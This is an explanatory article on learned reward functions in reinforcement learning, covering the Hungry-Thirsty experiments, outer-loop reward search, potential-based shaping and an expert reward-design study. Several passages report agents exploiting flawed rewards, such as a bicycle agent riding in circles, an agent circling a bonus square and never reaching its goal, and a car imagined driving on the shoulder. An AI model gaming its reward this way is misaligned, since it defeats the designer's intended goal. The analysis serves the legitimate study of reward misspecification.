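# Whether scoring a learned reward by true return after a fixed training budget protects the designer's intended behavior

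## Learning a reward in two loops and scoring it by true return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Usually a person writes the reward by hand. In some systems, a second program proposes many candidate rewards, trains a new agent on each, measures how well each agent achieved what the designer wanted, and keeps the reward whose agent did best. Researchers disagree about how much safety that measurement provides. The agent trains on a substitute for the designer's goal, and the search chose that substitute using one fixed amount of training, one kind of agent, and one environment.

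### The Hungry-Thirsty world

A small example illustrates most of the concepts. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated a grid of 36 squares, divided into four blocks of nine by walls with gaps the agent can pass through. Food is in one corner and water in another, in one of twelve possible layouts chosen at random and fixed for the agent's life. At each time step the agent takes one of six actions. It can eat, drink, or move north, south, east or west, though moves sometimes go wrong.

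The agent can eat only on the food square, and only when it is not thirsty. Eating makes it "not hungry" for one step. The agent can drink only on the water square. Drinking makes it "not thirsty", but thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. The designer wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and each such step earns one point. Drinking earns no points and matters only because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

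The state is everything about the current situation that the agent can use to choose an action. Here it consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty, which gives at most 144 states. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, and the return is the total reward over a run.

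Most learners also apply a discount, a factor γ slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the value Singh and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The learner tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. The designer's score is a plain count of not-hungry steps, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the discount belongs to the agent and does not enter that score. So even an agent that trains on the designer's own points is maximizing something slightly different from the designer's score.

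The true return is the total of what the designer really wants. Papers also call it fitness, extrinsic return or objective return. A reward's optimal policy is the behavior that would earn the most of that reward if learning were perfect. For the designer's points, the optimal policy is to shuttle between the water and the food, drinking when thirsty and eating when not.

The agent in this world learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. Each entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry it used toward the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the state it landed in. It mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. These updates spread value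 backward from the squares where reward arrives to the squares that lead there.

### Why a designer would train on some other reward

Suppose the agent trains on the designer's points, which are 1 for each step when it is not hungry and 0 otherwise. A thirsty agent that has never eaten has to find the water, drink, and reach the food before thirst returns. The closest two corners are five moves apart, so even an agent that walks straight from water to food can still eat on arrival only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). An agent that wanders at random takes far longer. Every reward is zero until the first meal, so the table gives drinking no higher value than walking into a wall.

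Researchers call such a signal sparse. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose only reward signal is whether it won or lost. A designer might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen, though capturing queens is not the designer's goal. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, the equivalent would be a reward for not being thirsty.

This is hard to reconcile with a maxim from Sutton and Barto's textbook that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote the maxim in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and observe that practitioners seldom follow it. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, adjusting it by hand until the agent did well on the real task. An automatic search makes the same kind of adjustments at a larger scale.

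Slow learning is only one reason to give an agent a different reward from the designer's. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an agent's goals should often differ from its designer's because real agents have limits. One of their test agents plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead in a small maze of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. From some squares, the agent must look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it can look only four steps ahead, a reward given only for eating provides no guidance there, and further training doesn't help. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

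Continued training makes up for a shortage of training time, so a reward chosen to speed up learning may eventually become unnecessary. More training does not remove a limit built into the agent, so a reward that compensates for such a limit may have to keep steering the agent away from the behavior that the true reward alone would favor.

All of this work assumes that the designer has written down the true return correctly. Sorg states this assumption and sets aside the case of a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalizes crashes, then discovers that it drives on the shoulder because nobody thought to forbid it. Searching over rewards cannot fix this omission, because the search would still look for the reward that gets the car there soonest, even if the car drives on the shoulder. The dispute over learned rewards is about what can still go wrong when the true return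 is correct.

### The two loops

The inner loop is the agent's ordinary training, and the outer loop is the search that changes the reward. Singh and colleagues, in the 2009 paper, ran them in their simplest form:

1. Take a candidate reward. In the Hungry-Thirsty world a candidate is four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The search covered 3,240 candidates.
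2. Draw a layout of the world at random and create a new agent with a blank table.
3. Let the agent live for a fixed number of steps (75,000 here), training all the while on the candidate reward.
4. Look back over everything that happened and compute the true return, here the number of not-hungry steps. The candidate reward plays no part in this count.
5. Repeat with new layouts and new agents, and average.
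6. After doing this for every candidate, keep the reward with the highest average.

In the fifth step, Singh and colleagues ran each candidate reward under a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates and scored it by the best average it reached. Each reward's score therefore came from an agent tuned to it.

In symbols, with the papers' differing notation brought into line, the search looks for

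$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(h)\,\big], \qquad h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle_{T}, \quad E \sim P.$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and $A(r)$ is the learner $A$ (the agent with its algorithm, network and settings) training on reward $r$. $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $T$ is the training budget, the number of steps the learner gets. The history $h$ is the full record of what the learner observed and did, $F(h)$ is the true return of that history, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draws. The chosen reward is the one under which this learner earns the most true return in $T$ steps, on average, in environments drawn from $P$.

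A reward $r$ affects its score only through what the learner does within the budget, and its optimal policy does not appear in the formula. Two rewards with opposite optimal policies can therefore tie if the learner doesn't learn enough for the difference to affect its behavior. The result also depends on everything held fixed, so a different reward may score highest if $T$, $A$ or $P$ changes. Taking the arg max over thousands of candidates is a further hazard, because it will select for anything that raises the score, whether or not the designer would recognize it as progress.

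Trying every candidate is feasible for a reward defined by four numbers, but not for one with thousands of adjustable parameters. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used gradients instead. Their reward is a neural network that takes the agent's entire history so far as input, including earlier episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), and outputs a number. The agent updates its policy several times using that number. The outer loop then calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would have changed the true return through those updates, and adjusts the parameters to increase it. Tracing this effect through a lifetime of thousands of updates takes too much computation, so they trace it through only a few and train a second network to estimate the true return still to come. When a lifetime ends, they keep the reward network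 but discard the policy and start another agent from random settings.

### Lifetime score and final score

Both searches use the lifetime score, which is the true return summed over all of training, including the clumsy early steps. The alternative is the final score, the true return of the policy that exists when the budget ends. Zheng and colleagues mention the final score as another possible objective, and Sorg describes a nearly equivalent one, in which the designer doesn't care what the agent does before a fixed point.

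The two can rank rewards differently. Suppose one reward gets an agent eating on 5% of steps from step 5,000 onward, and another leaves it exploring until step 50,000, after which it eats on 10% of steps. Over 75,000 steps the quick learner collects 3,500 points and the slow one 2,500, so the lifetime score favors the quick learner. The final score favors the slow one, whose policy at the end is twice as good. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

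The right score depends on what the budget represents. Singh and colleagues wrote about evolution, where an animal's life ends and every meal during it counts. They argue in the 2010 paper that fitness over a whole life usually depends more on how efficiently an agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach. But when an engineer trains a system and then puts it to work, its working life begins where the budget stops. Sorg correctly notes that one can describe a fixed horizon either as part of what the designer wants or as a fact about the world, as if all food vanished at step $T$, and that the mathematics is the same. If the food does not vanish, however, the score covers only the beginning of what the designer cares about.

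Experimenters sometimes create such a gap on purpose. In the maze study, Sorg and colleagues chose each reward by its results over 10,000 steps, then tested it for 200,000 steps to estimate its long-run performance.

### What "protects" can mean

People who assert or deny that scoring by true return protects the designer's intention may have any of three different claims in mind.

(a) The method protects the score. Under the scored conditions, an agent trained on the learned reward gets at least as much true return as one trained on the true reward. Sorg points out that this follows from the definition if the true reward is among the candidates, since the best candidate must score at least as well as every other. A real search achieves this only approximately, because it estimates averages from a limited number of runs.

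(b) The optimum is protected if the learned reward's optimal policy is also optimal for true return, so that an agent that learned perfectly would do what the designer wants. This depends only on the reward and the environment. Booth and colleagues use a test of this kind when they ask whether a reward "encodes the task". A reward that is as high for being hungry but not thirsty as for having eaten fails the test, because standing at the water and drinking forever is then an optimal policy. Some changes to a reward always preserve the optimal policies. Potential-based shaping is one, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

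(c) Protection in unscored conditions means that the trained agent pursues the designer's goal in situations the outer loop never sampled, whether its policy is fixed or it keeps learning from the same reward. This could fail in a Hungry-Thirsty world where thirst no longer interferes with eating, because an agent rewarded for avoiding thirst may keep walking to the water and lose eating time on every trip.

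None of these guarantees another. Suppose a reward defined by more than four numbers also gave an enormous bonus for a long sequence of moves that no learner found in 75,000 steps. The bonus would not lower its score, so (a) could hold, but its optimal policy would be to repeat the sequence over and over, so (b) would fail. Conversely, a shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still mislead a beginner for a long time, so (b) can hold while (a) fails. And (b) concerns only a perfect learner in the environments at hand, so it doesn't settle what an imperfect learner will do in a different one.

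Hardly anyone disputes (a). People disagree mainly about how far it supports (b) and (c). Those who treat the score as a safeguard expect it to support both to a large extent, since a reward that makes agents do well across many sampled worlds has probably captured something real about the goal. Others would secure (b) separately, by admitting only rewards whose form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The most sceptical doubt that any score of past behavior can establish (c), and some of them see an earlier problem in the candidate set $\mathcal{R}$. The Alignment Forum post *Reward function design: a starter pack* makes this complaint bluntly: if every reward in the set is bad, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help.

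## The case that scoring by true return protects the designer's goal

A designer can always include the true reward in the set of rewards being searched, so the search can do no worse than return the true reward. People who trust the score base their case on this observation. In their view, the designer's goal enters the system through the true return, and the learned reward is only a means of raising that return. Sorg and colleagues treat the reward as an adjustable setting of the agent, like the learning rate or the planning depth. They think that giving the agent the designer's own reward by habit confuses the designer's goal with the reward that guides the agent. They would choose a reward the way one chooses a learning rate, by how well the agent does with it, without asking whether it expresses the designer's goal.

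### Why the best-scoring reward cannot lose to the true one

Let $V(r)$ be the score of reward $r$, the average true return that the search maximizes. Let $r_F$ be the true reward, meaning the reward whose total over a life equals the true return of that life. In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues require the candidate set $\mathcal{R}$ to contain $r_F$. The search returns $r^{*}$, the candidate with the highest $V$, so

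$$V(r^{*}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V(r) \;\ge\; V(r_F).$$

The proof follows from the definition of a maximum. The inequality is strict whenever some candidate scores higher than the true reward, which happens often with simple learners. Sorg and colleagues extend the argument to a designer who also searches over the learner's other settings. A joint search over rewards and settings includes every combination available to a search over settings alone, so its best result cannot be lower.

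The guarantee holds for any learner, however crude, because the proof never looks inside the learner. It does depend on five conditions:

1. The true reward is among the candidates.
2. The search finds the candidate with the highest $V$, and not just a good one.
3. The values of $V$ are exact, not estimates.
4. The learner, the budget and the environments are the same when the designer uses the reward as when the search scored it.
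5. The true return measures what the designer really wants.

Small failures of the third condition do limited damage. Suppose every estimate $\hat{V}(r)$ lies within $\delta$ of $V(r)$, and the search returns the candidate $\hat{r}$ with the highest estimate. Then

$$V(\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \hat{V}(\hat{r}) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat{V}(r_F) - \delta \;\ge\; V(r_F) - 2\delta,$$

so the chosen reward falls short of the true one by at most $2\delta$. Keeping $\delta$ small for thousands of candidates at once takes many runs. An imperfect search does limited damage too, if the designer runs the winner and the true reward again in fresh environments and keeps whichever does better. Singh and colleagues don't claim to find a perfect maximum. They say in a footnote that they care about rewards that have an advantage over others.

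The last two conditions are harder to repair. If the agent lives ten times as long, or meets a different kind of environment, the inequality does not limit how badly $r^{*}$ may do. And if the true return leaves out something the designer cares about, as with the car on the shoulder, the guarantee applies to the true return but not to the designer's goal.

### What the early experiments found

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, Singh and colleagues compared the winner among the 3,240 candidates with two versions of the true reward. The simple version is the designer's points or a multiple of them. The other also lets the reward for hunger vary, so that hunger can carry a small penalty. Because the agent's life has a fixed length, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change how behaviors rank, so the two versions have the same optimal policies. Yet the simple version did very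 poorly and scored far below the other. Singh and colleagues offer a likely reason. The values in the agent's table start close to zero. If hunger carries a small penalty, the value of each action the agent tries falls below the values of those it hasn't tried, so it works through the alternatives. If hunger carries no penalty, the table hardly changes until the first meal.

Many candidates beat both versions. The best one was:

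| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends most of its life hungry, so the rewards in the top row matter most. In that row, the reward per step is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it is not. The agent experiences this difference when it drinks, possibly long before it has eaten anything, and Q-learning can spread it backward along the route to the water. Every reward that outscored the best version of the true reward had a positive thirst penalty, and the score peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards made water so attractive that the agent spent much more of its life not thirsty but ate less.

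Those rewards are the clearest small example of the protective claim. They were in the candidate set, and the search rejected them because their agents ate too little. The winning reward also passes a check by hand, which the search did not include. An agent loses 0.01 for each step it stands at the water and gains at least 0.5 from one meal, so a perfect learner trained on this reward would still eat.

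The second experiment, Boxes, uses the same grid with a box in two of its four corners. A closed box contains food. After the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the food escapes if the agent doesn't eat it then. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The search covered 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could earn any true return before then.

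When no food appeared in the first half of the agents' lives, the best reward penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 on most steps but by only 0.01 on steps when one of the boxes was half-open. Hungry agents were therefore penalized least for opening boxes. They spent the first half running between the boxes and opening them, and once the food appeared they collected it at a nearly constant rate. Agents trained on the best version of the true reward had to discover after step 10,000 that opening a box leads to food. Even then they mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, although running between the two yields a higher return in most layouts. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often than under the best reward, but they didn't stop to eat, so those rewards scored lower.

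The search could favor this kind of play only because it scored each agent's whole life, including the half when food was available. If scoring had stopped at step 10,000, all 54,000 rewards would have tied at zero.

### Why limited learners gain

Agents in these two worlds have too little time. The Foraging experiment in the 2010 paper examines the other kind of limit, which is built into the agent.

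Singh and colleagues tested an agent in the three-corridor worm maze from the planning study by Sorg and colleagues. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the agent can see it only from the same square. The agent builds a model of the world by counting what followed each action, then plans with that model, with no limit on how far ahead it looks. The model treats the current observation as the full state of the world, so the agent has no record of which corridors it has just checked. Once it has found a worm somewhere, its model keeps predicting food there. They averaged the number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps over 200 sampled environments. An agent acting at random ate 60.5. The agent trained on the true reward ate 1.1, because it got stuck. With the best reward from the search, the same agent ate 408.7.

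Each candidate reward in this search was a weighted sum of an eating term, which was 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, and a novelty bonus, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Because the worm keeps moving, the agent has to keep exploring all its life, and the bonus makes it explore systematically. The true reward would work for an agent that could work out where the worm might be. This agent instead makes a predictable mistake, which a different reward can offset.

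Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern with other limits. In their Dark Room world, the agent cannot tell two neighboring squares apart. When given the true reward, it keeps walking in and out of the room on the same side because its model wrongly predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In their Windy world, a fan blows the agent back, and the agent's model cannot represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. In both worlds, the best rewards penalize the agent for entering places where its predictions have been wrong, so it takes the longer route. The figures below are worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The Foraging row uses the same blind agent as above.

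| World | Acting at random | True reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for Foraging remembers which corridors it has checked. For the other two worlds, the reference agent is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares. A learned reward closes about two thirds of the gap in the first row and most of it in the last two.

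The gain from a better reward depends on how limited the agent is. When Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent could plan, a better reward made no difference to an agent that didn't plan at all, since it acted at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference to an agent that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm. The better reward helped at depths in between, and at some of them an agent with the learned reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the true reward.

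The Foraging result also shows that the guarantee implies little about the reward itself. The winning reward weighs novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and it suits this learner partly because the learner forages poorly. An agent with a good memory and a correct model, trained on the same reward, might well spend its life exploring the corridors instead of catching worms.

Singh and colleagues, however, give a reason to expect more than a good score. They propose that the reward captures what is constant across environments (food is always in boxes) and the agent's own learning captures what varies (which corners the boxes are in). If so, a reward chosen across many layouts should reflect the structure of the task. Their experiments support this only weakly, because the candidate rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes worlds could not depend on the agent's location. The designers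 had therefore already excluded the rewards that would have captured details of particular layouts.

### Improving the reward by gradient

The gradient search over many lifetimes grew out of a simpler method for a single agent. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how to improve a reward network while that agent trains. The agent's policy is a network with parameters $\theta$, which gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. The learned reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ is a second network with parameters $\eta$, and the agent trains on the true reward plus $\lambda$ times the learned one. Each round goes as follows:

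1. The agent acts for one episode under its current policy.
2. For each step $t$, the program computes $G_t$, the discounted sum of everything the agent earned from that step on, counting both the true and the learned reward.
3. The agent updates its policy to $\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Actions that came before a high total become more likely.
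4. The program works out how $\theta'$ would have changed if the learned reward had been slightly different. The learned reward enters the update only through $G_t$, so the derivative is
$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$
5. It estimates $\nabla_{\theta'} J$, the effect of a small change in the new policy on the true return $J$ alone. This should take a new episode, but Zheng and colleagues reuse the old one and correct for the difference between the two policies.
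6. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \,\nabla_\eta \theta'$. The program moves $\eta$ a small step in that direction.

Suppose the learned reward for drinking in the Hungry-Thirsty world went up a little. By the fourth step, moves toward the water would become more likely. If those moves tend to lead to meals, then by the fifth step the true return would rise, so the outer loop raises the reward for drinking. If the agent already drinks too much, the product is negative and the outer loop lowers that reward. The outer loop does the same job as the exhaustive search, but it adjusts one reward by small amounts instead of comparing finished lives.

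Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, training for 50 million steps on each. The agent with the learned reward beat the agent trained on the game score alone in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because they tuned the learned reward's settings for each game and reported the best result, while the other agent kept its default settings. They also ran five simulated robot tasks, without tuning for each task, in which the agent received the true reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped in four of them. In three of the five, an agent trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards, and on the HalfCheetah task it did better, so the learned reward had evidently captured much of the task.

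In the remaining robot task, Ant, the learned reward made the agent worse. The guarantee of "never worse" applies only to the best candidate reward, which does at least as well as a network that outputs zero everywhere and so leaves the agent with the true reward alone. Gradient steps don't find an exact maximum, so training may end with a worse reward, and the method doesn't compare the final result with training on the true reward alone.

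The 2018 method evaluates a reward only by its immediate effects, over a single policy update. In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues reduced this limitation by using a longer look-ahead and scoring the reward by return over an agent's whole lifetime. They did not specify which regularities the reward network should capture. In one grid world, three objects had hidden values drawn for each lifetime, from −1 to 1 for A, from −0.5 to 0 for B, and from 0 to 0.5 for C. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C had proved better. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime score with the return of a single episode, results got worse in three of the four worlds they tested, because a single-episode score penalizes an exploratory episode that ends badly even if the agent learns something from it.

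In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's preferred behavior, which made the policy less fixed and let the agent adapt quickly. This is good evidence that a flexible reward can learn real structure from lifetime scores alone. That structure includes when the swaps happen in the training worlds, so in a world without the swap, the same reward would punish the agent for doing the right thing.

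### A safeguard against a bad hint

Gupta and colleagues make the protective claim most directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, consider a designer who has a trustworthy but sparse true reward $r_p$ and also an auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, a hint that gives frequent feedback and may be wrong. In most of their experiments the agent trains on

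$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s) + \phi_2(s)\, r_p(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\, r_{\text{aux}}(s,a),$$

where the weights $\phi$ can differ from state to state. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the true return of the resulting policy. It also adjusts the agent's discount factor, with a penalty on high values, which favors rewards that give useful feedback quickly. If the hint leads the agent astray, the outer loop can set $\phi_3$ to zero. Gupta and colleagues write that this arrangement "can act as a safeguard against the emergence of sub-optimal behaviors" that a misaligned hint would cause.

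One of their tests is a grid with 100 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and a hint worth 50 points each time the agent enters the center. An agent trained on the sum of the two learned to circle the center and never reached the goal. With the adjustable weights, the agent learned to go to the goal. The weight on the hint fell below zero, so the learned reward penalized entering the center.

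In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 points. The hint rewarded it for copying a hand-built controller, or for doing the opposite in the harmful version. The second pair of columns shows MountainCar, in which an underpowered car earns 1 point for reaching a hilltop. One hint there rewarded a sound driving strategy, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

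| How the agent used the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, harmful hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The learned weights lowered the CartPole score by about 12 points when the hint was good and raised it by more than 460 when the hint was harmful. On the larger HalfCheetah task, Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for using the robot's motors, and of the methods they tried, only the two versions of their own method kept learning. These are clear successes, but the main comparison leaves out training on the true reward alone, which is the baseline the guarantee is about. The harm was also easy to detect, because a pole that falls after nine steps immediately lowers the true return.

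How much these results show depends partly on whether the inner loop runs until the agent stops improving. Gupta and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner converges to a fixed point for each reward, and their formula for the outer gradient is valid only there. In their experiments, however, the learner takes a set number of steps, as they explain in an appendix. Their lists of settings give 15 policy updates between reward changes in all four environments, and each round starts with the previous round's policy. They argue that the error is bounded if the learner ends up close to the fixed point, and that small changes in the reward should move the fixed point only slightly. That is plausible for these tasks, but the reported scores come from a policy that learned while its reward kept changing. A new agent trained to convergence on the final weights might behave differently.

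### Continuing correction after deployment

In both the 2018 method and the 2023 one, the reward keeps changing as long as the agent trains. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose the same for agents that work for people. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might come from exam results. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses those reports to adjust which measurements it rewards and how heavily. Silver and Sutton describe this as a two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of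 independent learning.

They see the arrangement as a safety advantage. An agent told to make paperclips would not have to pursue that reward to the end, because people would show concern long before it used up the world's resources, and the system would change the reward in response. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the target, and they concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

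The proposal has no fixed training budget because scoring never stops. But it also has no search that compares thousands of fresh lives and keeps the best, so the guarantee's inequality no longer applies, and protection depends on corrections arriving in time. User satisfaction also replaces the true return, although a user may be satisfied with a result that they would reject if they knew how the agent had achieved it. Corrections can't begin until somebody notices a problem, and they can't undo permanent harm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has replied that the proposal leaves the central alignment problem unsolved.

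## The case for requiring a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

The scoring method lets the agent train on a bad reward and relies on the true return to expose it. Other researchers would admit a learned reward only if its optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward, which they establish from the reward's mathematical form, without training any agent. The designer can then search among the admitted rewards using any measure of usefulness. A poor choice may slow training, but it does not change what a perfect learner would do.

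### A bonus the agent can collect forever

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

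An agent starts at the first of four positions on a straight track with a goal at the end. Each move costs 1 point, except that the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal before the last one. Going straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But one move forward and one move back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this as often as it likes. With no discount and no time limit, moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

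Subtracting 3 points for every move away from the goal repairs the reward. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, and the best plan is again to ride to the goal. The total bonus now depends only on how far along the track the agent is, so moving back exactly cancels the bonus from moving forward.

### The theorem

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell extends this repair to any task. Let Φ be a function that gives every state a number, its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how good it is to be there. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to the true reward

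$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is visible in a trajectory of three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$. The discounted sum of the additions is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

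Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends at $s_3$ and the designer sets the potential there to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Here are two routes from the same starting state, with γ = 0.9:

| Route | Potentials along the way | Additions at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 5, 8, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, −8 | −2 |
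| Detour | 2, 1, 4, 0 | −1.1, 2.6, −4 | −2 |

The direct route gives the agent more encouragement early on, as intended, but both routes end up 2 points lower. The same happens over any number of steps. If $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the discounted true reward that policy π earns from $s_0$, its value with the added reward is $V^\pi(s_0) - \Phi(s_0)$. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

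This protects more than the best policy. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best one with the added reward also falls 5 points short without it. An imperfect learner therefore cannot score well on the shaped reward while doing badly on the true one, as the bicycle agent did.

Unlike the score in the outer loop, the result doesn't depend on the training budget, because the proof is about which policies are optimal, however an agent learns them. With a potential-based addition, the optimal policies stay the same even if the designer trains ten times longer than planned. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but the added rewards still cancel in the total, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

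The theorem's proof discounts the true reward at the agent's rate, so if the designer counts points without a discount, potential-based shaping does not remove that mismatch. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when episodes are finite, potentials must be zero in all terminal states for the guarantee to hold. If an episode stops after 200 steps in a state with nonzero potential and γ is 0.99, about 13% of that potential remains in the discounted return, so the agent gains a little by ending in a state with high potential.

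The theorem also has a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward that lacks the potential-based form may make a bad policy optimal, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number. A designer who knows the environment can use other changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all those that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

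In the Hungry-Thirsty world, a designer could give every "not thirsty" state a potential of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a thirsty agent would gain 0.495 for drinking, lose 0.005 for each further step without thirst, and lose 0.5 when thirst returned. It would learn early that water is useful, but it could not gain reward just by staying free of thirst. The four-number rewards in the original search cannot express this, because the added reward depends on the change from one state to the next.

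### How often experts change the best policy by accident

Booth and colleagues measured how often people get this wrong when nothing in the procedure prevents it. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. Each participant tried about four rewards on average and submitted the combination they thought best. Participants whose agents placed in the top ten earned a bonus. The first 12 participants worked on the 6×6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

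Booth and colleagues then checked each submitted reward with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the world. Value iteration repeatedly updates every state's value to the most the agent can get from one action, counting the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows, and stops when the values have almost stopped changing. They ran it once on the designer's points and once on the participant's reward, then ran both policies for 100 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. If the counts matched, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water.

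| Participants with a valid reward | Food and water in adjacent corners | Food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid (12 people) | 10 | 4 |
| 4×4 grid (18 people) | 15 | 10 |
| Everyone (30 people) | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

One of the invalid rewards came from a participant who explained it as a ranking. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and being both hungry and thirsty was worst:

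| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

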